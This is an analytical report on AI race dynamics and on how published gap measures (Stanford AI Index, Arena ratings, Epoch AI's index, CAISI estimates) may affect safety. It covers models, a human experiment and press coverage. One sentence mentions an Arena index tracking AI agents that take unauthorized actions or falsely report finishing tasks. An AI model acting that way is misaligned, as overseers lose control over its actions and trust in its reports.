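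Kocourek and Eugen Kováč returned to the question in a 2026 working paper with the same title. According to Ding's summary, the paper works out when revealing progress discourages a rival from continuing. In both this paper and Kocourek's earlier one, firms choose whether to disclose their progress, so they disproportionately announce leads they expect to deter rivals. An independent index reports close races as well as wide gaps, and the follower's progress as well as the leader's. So even if company announcements usually deterred rivals, an index might not.

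Chen and Liu (2024), in *Chasing Contests*, model a choice closer to the publisher's. In their contest, a leader needs one more breakthrough and a chaser needs two. The organizer either announces the chaser's first breakthrough immediately or announces only the final result. Hiding the chaser's progress never makes the chaser give up earlier. A likely reason is that an announcement alerts the leader, who in Kocourek's model increases its effort by about half once the follower draws level. If so, publishing a narrowing gap could discourage the side that is catching up. But Chen and Liu's leader is present-biased, meaning that it gives too much weight to immediate costs and tends to put off work, so the result may not apply to a leader that is already working as hard as it can.

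### How hostility changes the effect of a gap

A follower can work harder without becoming more dangerous, for example by hiring more researchers while keeping all its precautions. Stafford and colleagues therefore model the decision to deploy a risky technology separately from the growth of knowledge. In their model, two states learn at uncertain rates, so the one behind may catch up or overtake. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, build the most powerful version of the technology it can, or build a weaker version it understands better. Building the more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt both sides.

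Stafford and colleagues find that the effect of a gap depends on how hostile the states are and how capable the laggard is. If hostility is moderate, or the laggard is too weak to have much chance even by cutting corners, the laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up, so shared risk is lower with a gap than in a close race. If hostility is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it gambles on the risky technology while it is behind. Shared risk then falls once it catches up, because it has a good chance without gambling. This second result conflicts with the safety rule in Armstrong's model, where a wider lead always lets the leader be more careful.

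The paper's example is a new American weapon. Britain would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to build it first, but Russia might. The same estimated gap of eight months could therefore be harmless between two companies that can accept each other's success, but dangerous between two governments that can't. The leader may also deploy early to stop a reckless rival from deploying first.

Stafford and colleagues compare races with different gaps, but not known gaps with hidden ones. Their result helps to identify which gaps are dangerous. Reporting such a gap can't make the laggard more capable, and whether it adds to the danger depends on what the laggard would otherwise have believed.

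### An experiment on an idealized AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, observed how people behave when they can trade safety for speed. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each playing a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more immediately, with 2.4 units against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, which gives an expected length of nine rounds.

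The player who had gone further won 100 units, and tied players split the prize. Only a player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the task. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

These rules let a player edge ahead at little risk. Two players who chose Safe for nine rounds would tie and earn 59 units each. If one of them switched to Unsafe for a single round, that player would win. Even in the 90% group, their chance of a setback would be only 10%, and their expected earnings would rise to about 99 units. The race is therefore as decisive as in Armstrong's original model, where the smallest lead always wins.

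Before collecting any data, the researchers publicly registered their main hypotheses so that they could not choose them later to fit the results. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe. But the 60% and 90% groups behaved almost identically, and attitudes to risk did not significantly predict Unsafe choices.

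The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing that people were not behaving as their model predicted. Unsafe choices were somewhat more common in that group. (A figure caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the test statistics and the rest of the analysis point this way.)

The findings that gave the paper its title come from an exploratory analysis, in which the researchers looked for patterns they had not registered in advance. The analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants from the second round onward. Most clearly, players tended to follow their opponents. If an opponent had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round were about 1.8 times as high (coefficient 0.607). For someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, that raises the probability to about 65%.

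The evidence on position is less solid. The table shows how the two estimates change with the method of analysis. A negative number in the last column means that players who were further ahead chose Unsafe less.

| Analysis | Opponent just chose Unsafe | Each step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed model, including the player's first-round choice | 0.607 (*p* = 0.002) | −0.296 (*p* = 0.048) |
| Detailed model, without the first-round choice | 0.640 (*p* = 0.001) | −0.238 (*p* = 0.113) |
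| Preregistered type of model, with a separate baseline for each pair | 0.282 (*p* = 0.057) | −0.286 (*p* = 0.064) |
| Simpler model with one overall effect of position | 0.832 (*p* < 0.001) | 0.065 (not significant) |

Being ahead significantly reduced Unsafe play in only one of these analyses, and that result was barely significant. The negative estimates also apply only to rounds that followed a Safe choice by both players. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the coefficients in the first row's model add up to about +0.17, so being ahead went with slightly more Unsafe play. The effect of being ahead is hard to isolate partly because choosing Unsafe moves a player ahead. People who keep choosing it tend to lead, which can hide any tendency for leaders to become more careful.

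The payoffs could also explain why players who were behind took risks. A player who was sure to lose had no reason to choose Safe, because Unsafe paid more in every round and losers could not suffer a setback. Such a player might choose Unsafe without fearing falling behind or hoping to catch up. Players also could not ease off in the way the discouragement effect predicts, because their only choices were to advance by one step or by 1.5.

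To explain the behaviour, Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population of players who imitate successful strategies. Some always choose Safe, some always choose Unsafe, and the rest start with either Safe or Unsafe and then copy their opponent's last move. When players strongly imitate success, always choosing Unsafe does best at a maximum risk of 10%, copying after an Unsafe start does best at 60%, and copying after a Safe start does best at 90%. None of these strategies depends on who is ahead, so the simulation supports copying as an explanation but adds little evidence that falling behind drives people to take risks.

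If laboratories are influenced more by what their rivals do than by who is ahead, information about how carefully rivals work could affect safety more than information about their rank. A laboratory that sees a competitor skip a test may skip it too, whichever of them ranks higher.

### A treatment that would test publication

The experiment can't show whether publishing a rival's position makes a race more dangerous, because every participant could see both players' last choices, earnings, accumulated risk and progress. Players who suffered a setback lost their own earnings but did not harm their opponent, whereas the warnings about AI races concern disasters that hurt everyone. The players were also individuals recruited online, 44% of them from South Africa and 11% from Poland, who had much less at stake than a company or a government.

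A direct test would show the gap to some randomly chosen pairs and hide it from others. Removing the progress display would not be enough to hide it, because a player who sees the opponent's choices can add up the steps, and a player who chooses Safe and receives 0.6 instead of 1 knows that the opponent chose Unsafe. But if the researchers hid choices and earnings from only one group, players in that group also couldn't copy their opponents, and the researchers couldn't tell whether a difference between the groups came from hiding the gap or from hiding the opponent's choices.

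One solution is to hide choices and round-by-round earnings in every group, and give a head start to one randomly chosen player in each pair. The groups would then differ only in whether the researchers announced the head start. Random assignment would also ensure that the leader was not simply the person who had taken more risks.

The size of the head start should vary, because the theories make opposite predictions about small and large gaps. Over nine rounds, a player who always chose Unsafe would gain 4.5 steps on an opponent who always chose Safe, so a head start of half a step is easy to overcome and one of six steps is almost impossible to overcome. If Ding's reasoning applies, announcing the small lead should make the follower push to catch up. If the discouragement effect applies, announcing the large lead should make the follower give up, so players would need a third option of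 standing still to save money. Another group could receive only a range, such as "up to two steps", to test whether a range does less harm than an exact figure.

A setback would wipe out both players' earnings, so that they share the risk. The main result should be how often setbacks happen rather than how often the follower chooses Unsafe, because an announcement might make the follower reckless but the leader more careful.

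If announcing the gap changed behaviour by 0.3 standard deviations, such an experiment would need about 175 pairs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. An effect of that size is roughly the difference between the 10% group and the higher-risk groups in the existing study, for which Fernández Domingos and Han analysed about 175 pairs in total. Testing two sizes of head start, each with and without an announcement, would take four groups, or about 700 pairs.

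## The Stanford AI Index's report that the US–China gap has closed

Competitors in the real race already receive announcements about who is ahead. One that attracted wide press coverage came from the AI Index, a yearly collection of AI statistics that Stanford HAI produces under a committee of academics and industry experts. The highlights of the 2026 edition, published on April 13, included the finding that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed".

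Stanford HAI based this conclusion on two ratings from Arena in March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was rated 1,503, and Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, from the Chinese company ByteDance, was rated 1,464. The difference of 39 points is 2.7% of the lower rating.

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) compared the best American and Chinese models on four tests and gave the American lead in percentage points. The gap had been much wider in 2023.

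| Test | Subject | End of 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 17.5 | 0.3 |
| MMMU | Expert questions with images | 13.5 | 8.1 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 24.3 | 1.6 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 31.6 | 3.7 |

Gaps like these shrink partly because the tests become too easy. When both countries' models answer nearly every question correctly, the better one can't score much higher than the other. Stanford HAI warned in the same edition that many prominent tests were reaching that point. Arena ratings avoid this particular problem because they have no maximum.

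### How Arena turns votes into ratings

A visitor to Arena types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous affect the rankings. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes on a publicly released model before listing it.

The site originally used Elo ratings, the chess system, which gives recent games more weight because players improve. LMSYS, in *Chatbot Arena* (2023), explained why the site was switching to a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model. A released AI model mostly stays the same, so the method treats each model's strength as fixed and finds the ratings that best fit all the votes at once. If two models have ratings *A* and *B*, the first should win this share of the votes between them:

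1 / (1 + 10^[(*B* − *A*)/400])

The formula gives 56% for a lead of 39 points. Arena counts a tie as half a win for each side, so if a fifth of the votes were ties, the stronger model would win about 46% of the votes and lose 34%.

By this measure, Chinese developers have caught up considerably. Rogelberg (2026), in *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*, reported that in May 2023 the top American model had more than 1,300 points and the top Chinese model fewer than 1,000. A model with a 300-point lead wins about 85% of votes.

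### Why 2.7% has no fixed meaning

The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding the same number to every rating doesn't change its predictions, but it does change the percentage gap. Arena explains in a technical post that it normally multiplies its statistical estimates by 400 and adds 1,000 so that they resemble chess ratings, a step it calls "purely cosmetic".

| Change to every rating | US model | Chinese model | Gap | Expected share of votes for US model |
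|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 1,000 | 503 | 464 | 8.4% | 56% |
| None | 1,503 | 1,464 | 2.7% | 56% |
| Add 1,000 | 2,503 | 2,464 | 1.6% | 56% |

Celsius temperatures have the same problem. Zero is only the freezing point of water, so a day at 20°C is not twice as hot as a day at 10°C.

Arena, then called LMArena, published its ranking software with a worked example, described in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*. In that example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was rated 1,124 and a version of DeepSeek-R1 was rated 1,074, a gap of 50 points or 4.6%. In the 2026 Index, a 49-point gap between two other models comes to 3.4%. The two gaps imply almost the same split of votes, but the first is a third larger as a percentage because the ratings in the example are lower.

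The level of the ratings has also shifted over time. LMSYS rated the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 1,201 in December 2023, but its rating was 1,322 in the data that Stanford HAI exported in 2026, even though the model had not improved.

### One gap "closed" and another "reopened"

Stanford HAI used the same ratings to compare open-weight models with closed ones, and described that gap quite differently.

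| Comparison | Earlier gap | Gap in March 2026 | Stanford HAI's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best closed model and best open-weight model | 7 points (August 2024) | 49 points | "reopened" |
| Best US model and best Chinese model | 5 points (February 2025) | 39 points | "effectively closed" |

Both gaps had grown from almost nothing to a few dozen points. The best open-weight model, GLM-5, is also Chinese, so both March figures are Claude Opus 4.6's lead over a Chinese model. A 49-point lead corresponds to 57% of votes and a 39-point lead to 56%, so it is hard to see why one gap should count as open and the other as closed.

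The size of the US–China gap in February 2025 is uncertain. The 2025 edition put it at 23 points, or 1.7%, and the 2026 edition puts it at 5 points, or 0.4%. Part of the difference may come from "style control", an adjustment for features such as the length and formatting of answers, which Stanford HAI says was used for the 2026 data. By either figure, the American lead was larger in March 2026 than in February 2025. The increase may be ordinary fluctuation, since the gap jumps whenever a leading company releases a model, but it does not suggest that the gap was still closing.

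Counting the leading models gives a different impression, because only one of the 15 highest-rated models in the Index's chart of text ratings, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, was Chinese. The 15 ratings span about 46 points, and many of their margins of error overlap, so the models' exact order means little.

### What the votes leave out

People on Arena judge answers they can read in one sitting. A model that can finish a day's programming unaided and a model that fails halfway may answer an everyday question equally well, so the votes may not reflect a large difference on long tasks. The votes are also a poor measure of dangerous capabilities, because few visitors ask for a working cyberattack, and a model with good safeguards would refuse and might lose the vote.

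The leaderboard also leaves out internal models. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, it includes only models generally available to the public. Companies test unreleased models on the site under codenames, but Arena adds a model's score to the public leaderboard only if the company later releases the model.

Stanford HAI acknowledges that voters may prefer an incorrect answer and that the order, length or style of the answers can sway them. The 2026 edition cites a 2025 analysis by Singh and colleagues, who argued that companies can test variants of a model privately, which makes the published scores harder to compare. They also found that training on Arena-style data improves results on tests derived from Arena. Stanford HAI therefore recommends using the ratings to complement other evidence. It put the warning about adaptation to Arena in the highlight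 immediately after the one about China.

Arena has since begun to measure some of what its votes miss. In July 2026 it launched a leaderboard that accounts for factual accuracy as well as preference. In October, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*, it added an index of how AI agents behave in real use, including whether they take unauthorized actions or falsely report that they have finished a task.

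### How the press reported the finding

The wording first grew stronger in the Stanford institute's own summary, *Inside the AI Index*, where Lynch (2026) wrote under the heading "The Lead Evaporates" that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead". On the same day, the American trade publication SiliconANGLE left out both "appears" and "nearly" in its headline, *China has erased the US lead in AI* (2026).

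Caixin Global ran its "near-parity" headline the next day. Two days after that, the Indian outlet Business Today (2026) reported that the gap had narrowed "to near zero" and added that American policymakers had counted on the old lead as a strategic buffer. Rogelberg's article in Fortune was more careful than most because it compared Arena points in 2023 with those in 2026.

Other outlets made mistakes with the numbers. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) put the gap at 2.7%, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The older figures are test scores from the 2025 edition, which dated them to the end of 2023 and included a smaller gap of 13.5 points. The article then described the American lead as "less than three percentage points", but Arena ratings are not percentages. The United Nations University reported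 that six companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, were within 25 points of one another. Stanford HAI had said this of only four companies, all American, and DeepSeek was 79 points behind Anthropic. The mistake is easy to make because the highlight mentions four companies and then lists ratings for six.

Neither Rogelberg nor The Next Web reported Stanford HAI's doubts about Arena. Fudan University, in Shanghai, repeated the 2.7% figure in its summary but also relayed a warning that governments should not let single test results replace a broader judgement of what AI can do in practice.

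### Where the 3% figure came from

The October figure of around 3 percent in China Daily came from Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company. It looks like an update of Stanford's 2.7% but measures something else. The Chinese news site Guancha explained how it was calculated in *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026), an article reporting that the American lead had fallen to a record low of 3%. Bloomberg Intelligence used LiveBench, which scores models on questions, puzzles and tasks. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and the best Anthropic model scored 83.4.

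| | Stanford HAI | Bloomberg Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Source of scores | Votes on Arena | Test results on LiveBench |
| Chinese model | Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
| Date of comparison | March 2026 | September 2026 |
| Scores | 1,503 and 1,464 | 83.4 and 81.1 |
| Gap | 2.7% | About 3% |

A percentage makes more sense for LiveBench, where a score of zero means a model got nothing right, but it can still mislead near the top of the scale. V4.1 Flash fell 18.9 points short of a perfect 100, and the Anthropic model fell 16.6 points short. A reader could fairly say either that the Chinese model scored 3% lower or that its shortfall was about 14% larger.

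The two series also differ for the spring. ChinaTechNews.com (2026) reports in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, after an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. Bloomberg's figures therefore still showed a substantial American lead in the weeks after Stanford HAI announced that the gap had effectively closed. China Daily credited each figure to its publisher and did not claim that they were the same measure. But it did not mention LiveBench or Arena, so readers could easily think the two similar percentages confirmed each other.

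Robert Lea, the analyst behind the 3% figure, warned that such rankings change and that a high rank might not bring in money. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese.

### What the headline could do

News of near-parity is the most dangerous kind in Armstrong's model, but the main competitors learned little from the Index. Arena's leaderboard is public, so Anthropic and ByteDance could see the 39-point gap before Stanford HAI published it. The Index mostly drew more attention to the comparison among officials, investors and journalists, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard. None of the press coverage identifies a company or government that cut its precautions as a result.

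A more likely harm is a bad decision by someone who takes the headline literally. The government in the earlier hypothetical example would not impose its safety delay if it read that the gap had "effectively closed". If CAISI's estimate of a gap of about eight months, published less than three weeks later, was closer to the truth, that government would have given up the benefit of the delay unnecessarily.

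Withholding the comparison would have achieved little, since anyone could have copied the two ratings from Arena's website. Stanford HAI could have described them better by writing that people comparing short answers would prefer the best American model about 56% of the time, up from about 51% in February 2025. Some readers would still call that near-parity, and for everyday chat they would have a point. But they would know that the figure described people's preferences, and they would not think the gap had closed when it had recently widened.

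Lynch says the AI Index began as an effort to bring rigour and transparency to a fast-moving field. Companies now disclose less about their models, and their average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures this disclosure, fell from 58 to 40 in a year. In the AI Index's 2025 edition, Stanford HAI argued that consistent measurement is important because test results can influence government policy and purchasing.

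A yearly record goes out of date. In October, China Daily was still quoting the March gap, although Stanford HAI had warned that newer models might already have surpassed its scores. But each edition stays public, so readers can compare it with the previous one and find the two different figures for February 2025.

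## Epoch AI's estimates of how many months Chinese and open models are behind

Measuring the lag in months avoids one problem with Stanford's 2.7%, because the length of a month doesn't depend on where anyone sets the scale. According to Epoch AI, American companies have built every model at the public frontier since 2023, and Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months. Epoch calculates the lag by combining many test scores into one number for each model, then comparing when American and Chinese models reached the same number.

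### From many tests to one scale

A benchmark is a standard set of test tasks. Tests that are too easy hide differences between good models, as in Stanford HAI's older comparisons, and Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that tests that are too hard hide differences between bad ones. A benchmark can separate models only while they score in the middle range, and models now pass through that range quickly, so no single benchmark works well for comparing a model from 2023 with one from 2026.

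Their solution is similar to item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that infers ability and test difficulty together. Suppose two pupils sit different exams and both get 70%. You can't tell from their marks alone who is better. But if other pupils sat both exams and did worse on the second, the pupil who got 70% on the second is probably stronger.

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this idea to 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

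1 / (1 + exp[−*α*(*C* − *D*)])

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. When applied to exams, the formula usually gives a pupil's chance of answering one question correctly. Epoch AI treats a whole benchmark as one question, so the formula gives a share of the available marks instead. Arena's ratings use the same S-shaped curve, with a rival model in place of the benchmark.

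Two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, show what the slope does.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Capability points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models near its own level more sharply, but WeirdML remains useful over a wider range.

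Epoch AI estimates models' capabilities from their benchmark scores. A score of 72% on ARC-AGI implies a capability of 150, while 49% on WeirdML implies 145, so no single value exactly fits a model that gets both scores. The software therefore finds the model capabilities and the benchmark difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores together, and gives each model a range as well as a central estimate. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included. The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power.

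The scale has no natural zero or unit, so a percentage gap on it would be as arbitrary as one between Arena ratings. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

The software fits all the scores together, so new results can change a model's score even if nobody has retested that model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 by 7.8 points in the data behind Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis, and by 10.7 points in the data Epoch AI used on September 1.

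### From scores to months

For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model available and works out how long ago the best American model was last at or below that level. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal, and averages the daily lags.

In the September data, for example, Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on July 16, 2026, scored 157.33. The first American model to score at least that high was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which was released on March 5 and scored 158.55. Kimi K3 was therefore 4.4 months behind on its release day.

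One day earlier, the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, at 153.55. The American frontier had passed that score on December 11, 2025, so the lag was 7.1 months. Kimi K3's release cut the lag by almost three months. The lag then grew by a day each day, reaching 5.9 months by September 1, because no Chinese model in the data had beaten Kimi K3. An average lag is steadier but can obscure the current one.

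Epoch AI's published results use several versions of this method.

| Data or publication date | Models that are behind | Average lag | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 to December 2025 | Chinese | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | not given |
| January 2023 to October 2025 | Open-weight | 3 months | 7 points |
| January to May 2026 | Open-weight | 4 months | 8 points |
| October 2026 | Open-weight, on cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | not given |

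The 14-month maximum is the time between OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed it. The three-month figure has a wide margin of error. Epoch AI's central estimate was 3.5 months, but its 90% confidence interval stretched from 1.1 months to 5.3. The interval for the score gap ran from 0 to 14 points.

In its open-weight estimates, Epoch AI counts a follower as level with an earlier leader unless the leader's advantage is statistically significant. To test this in May 2026, it repeatedly drew random samples of the benchmark scores and recalculated the index. An open-weight model had "caught up" if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. Requiring the model to have a higher central estimate than the leader instead would have raised the lag from four months to six.

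Under the lenient rule, a model that is behind could seem closer to the leader just because few people have tested it. When evaluators know less about a model, its range of plausible scores is wider, so it more easily counts as level with a better one.

Comparing the seven-month average for Chinese models directly with the three-month average for open-weight models is also a mistake, because the best open-weight model has not always been Chinese, even though nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. Llama 3.1-405B, from the American company Meta, was on par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model of the time, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. That brief tie lowers the open-weight average but not the Chinese one.

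### The same gap at different speeds

Epoch AI found that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year. The table converts score gaps into months at both rates and at a hypothetical 28 points a year.

| Score gap | Frontier gains 6 points a year | 14 points a year | 28 points a year |
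|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 10 months | 4.3 months | 2.1 months |
| 8 points | 16 months | 6.9 months | 3.4 months |

If the frontier sped up from 14 points a year to 28, a headline that the gap in months had halved would be accurate, but readers would probably think the followers had caught up.

Epoch AI's figure of four months for an 8-point gap implies that the frontier advances two points a month, compared with 1.2 in this trend. The lenient catch-up rule explains most of the difference. Under the stricter rule, the same gap is six months, which implies 1.3 points a month.

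A lag in months also doesn't measure how long a follower would need to catch up if the leader stopped, because that depends on the follower's speed. Between DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026, the best Chinese score rose by 17.6 points, or about 12 points a year. On the day Moonshot released Kimi K3, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was 5.2 points ahead, which is about five months of progress at that rate. This assumes that Chinese companies would improve as fast without newer American models to learn from, which is doubtful if distillation matters much.

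### Why late-2026 estimates ran from three months to nine

Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on December 3, 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Seven weeks earlier, Epoch AI had estimated a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. Ahmed had reported in November that the Chinese lag might reach nine months, which is more a projection than a measurement.

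The estimates rely on different tests. Raschka used scores collected by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models on a broad range of tasks, whereas Epoch AI's October figure covers one skill. Even on that skill, the UK's AISI had found a lag of four to seven months in July. The US government used another set of tests for its May estimate of about eight months.

The estimated gap seems to depend heavily on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. Open models were roughly four to six months behind on the nine public ones and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark, and Epoch AI says that developers of open-weight models plausibly do so more aggressively, which is one reason its four-month figure may be too low.

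The estimates also depend on whether they cover open models or Chinese models. The best American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind, twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. An estimate for all Chinese models includes some that nobody outside the company can download, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

All these estimates compare released models. Epoch AI thinks its estimate may understate the true gap because leading closed laboratories sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Chinese companies could be holding models back too, but the open-weight developers among them have less reason to, because releasing strong models is how they win users.

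Using private instead of public benchmarks adds about four months to the estimated lag, and using the strict catch-up rule instead of the lenient one adds two. If these effects simply add up, two publishers who agree on every test score could report lags of three months and nine months because of these choices alone. Measuring just before a major Chinese release instead of just after it can add almost three more months.

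### Lewis's objection

Lewis argued in *General capability* (August 2026) that no existing measure of AI capability has a good vertical axis. People want an interval scale, on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement. Celsius is an interval scale because warming from 20° to 30° is the same increase as warming from 70° to 80°. Lewis doubts that a rise from 130 to 140 on Epoch AI's index is the same improvement as a rise from 140 to 150.

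Lewis's main reason is that the intervals come from the formula. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the S-shaped curve makes a rise from 27% to 50% worth one unit of capability and a rise from 50% to 88% worth two. But other curves can fit benchmark data just as well, and they would space the models differently. He compares this to IQ, where the gap between 85 and 100 equals the gap between 130 and 145 only because psychologists defined the scale that way.

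He considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem by itself, because the broad picture would look similar with another curve. He is more concerned that people design new benchmarks to separate the models current at the time. By his calculation, benchmarks released since the start of 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and many of them test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models excel. Part of the jump from 6 points a year to 14 could therefore come from the tests. If so, the table converting points into months at those two speeds is also partly an artefact of the tests.

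Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so in theory a 10-point jump should be equally "impressive" anywhere on it, but adds that other things people care about may not be linear in index points. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model can complete about half the time. By that ratio, the 5-point gap between Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 would mean that one model could handle tasks about twice as long as the other. As Lewis argues, neither description of the gap is more correct.

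Lewis also posted the essay on the forum LessWrong, as *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*. Readers there replied that different measures of AI agree, and one cited a correlation of 0.85 between Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizons. Lewis accepted this as partial support for the idea that some models are more capable in general, but the correlation is evidence for the order of the models, not the distances between them.

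Estimates of relative standing depend mostly on the order of the models. To find out how many months behind Kimi K3 was, one needs to know only that it ranked above every American model released before March 5 and below GPT-5.4 Pro. Stretching or squeezing the scale would change the number of points between the models but not that date. The objection therefore has little effect on a lag found by matching dates, though it does undermine gaps measured in points and claims about the frontier's speed.

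This reply is limited because the order depends on which skills the benchmarks cover, so adding more coding tests would favour whichever country is better at coding. The matched date also depends on when companies choose to release models. If OpenAI had never released GPT-5.4 Pro, the frontier would not have passed Kimi K3's score until GPT-5.5 Pro on April 23. The lag would then have been 2.8 months instead of 4.4, even though what either country could build would not have changed.

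Even if a lag is measured perfectly, readers can't tell from it whether seven months is a lot. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* suggests judging this by tracking milestones directly and putting sample outputs side by side. A publisher could give the lag in months and also name some tasks that the leading model completes and the follower fails.

### Why Epoch AI publishes, and whom it helps

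Most of Epoch AI's stated reasons for the index concern the pace of progress rather than who is ahead. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* presents it as a way to follow trends over longer periods, notice changes in speed and give other researchers a better measure than a single benchmark. Ho and colleagues hope it could give early warning if AI began to speed up its own development. In tests on simulated data, their method reliably detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months.

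Early warning of that kind doesn't require comparing countries. Epoch AI could drop its estimate of the Chinese lag and still detect an acceleration, although anyone could recalculate the lag from its published scores and release dates. The open-weight estimate has a separate purpose, which is to track how quickly frontier capabilities become widely accessible, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

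The index also has ties to the companies it measures. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind it, and two members of the company's safety team are among the authors. Epoch AI's *Overview* discloses this and describes the index itself as an independent product to which Epoch AI has full rights. Epoch AI faced an earlier dispute over FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark, which OpenAI had funded. Tamay Besiroglu, then its associate director, acknowledged on LessWrong in January 2025 that Epoch AI should have been more open about OpenAI's involvement.

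Funding need not bias an index whose formula and code are public, though choosing the benchmarks still leaves room for judgement. Epoch AI runs some tests itself and collects other results from independent leaderboards, partly because developers may report only their best scores.

A critic could also object that a better measuring tool helps companies build more capable models. This has some basis, since Anthropic has adapted the index for its own use, according to *Epoch AI*, a reference page that summarizes the company's documentation. But Anthropic's version relies mostly on hundreds of its own benchmarks, so Epoch AI mainly contributed a convenient way to combine measurements the company already had. That probably saves some effort, but it advances capabilities much less than a new training method would.

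### Do rivals already know?

Anthropic's version also supports the main defence of publishing estimates for released models, which is that competitors already know where they stand, so an independent estimate mostly informs everyone else. Ho and colleagues stress that their method is cheap because it combines existing results, so a rival could look up nearly all the scores in the index. Unlike Epoch AI, a rival can also compare a released model with its own unreleased work.

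A developer can know its model's scores without believing them. If DeepSeek believed its own figures for V4 Pro, it could have learned something unwelcome from CAISI's less favourable evaluation.

Officials, investors and journalists rarely have the staff to compare 41 benchmarks. Without a published estimate, they would have to rely on company announcements.

But some of these outsiders decide how much money, computing power and freedom a laboratory gets, and the estimate may be news to them even if every engineer in the country already knew it. The defence therefore answers the objection that an index gives rival laboratories new information, but it doesn't address the concern about provoking rival governments.

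The defence fails for internal models because rivals can't test them, while evaluators sometimes can. Epoch AI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before its release, and its May data include results from versions of GPT-5.5 marked as pre-release. Publishing such a score early would give competitors new information about the leader's position. Waiting until the model was public would delay the score for outside readers by a few weeks, and by then competitors could run the tests themselves.

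## The US government's evaluations of Chinese models

A government can access AI models that a private group like Epoch AI usually can't, but it also has a stake in the result. CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, and in May 2026 it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models.

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST (2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans in June 2025 to turn it into industry's main government contact for AI testing. The following month, the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) directed CAISI to study leading Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and to publish evaluations "as appropriate". That wording lets the government decide whether to publish, so CAISI may have evaluated models without telling the public.

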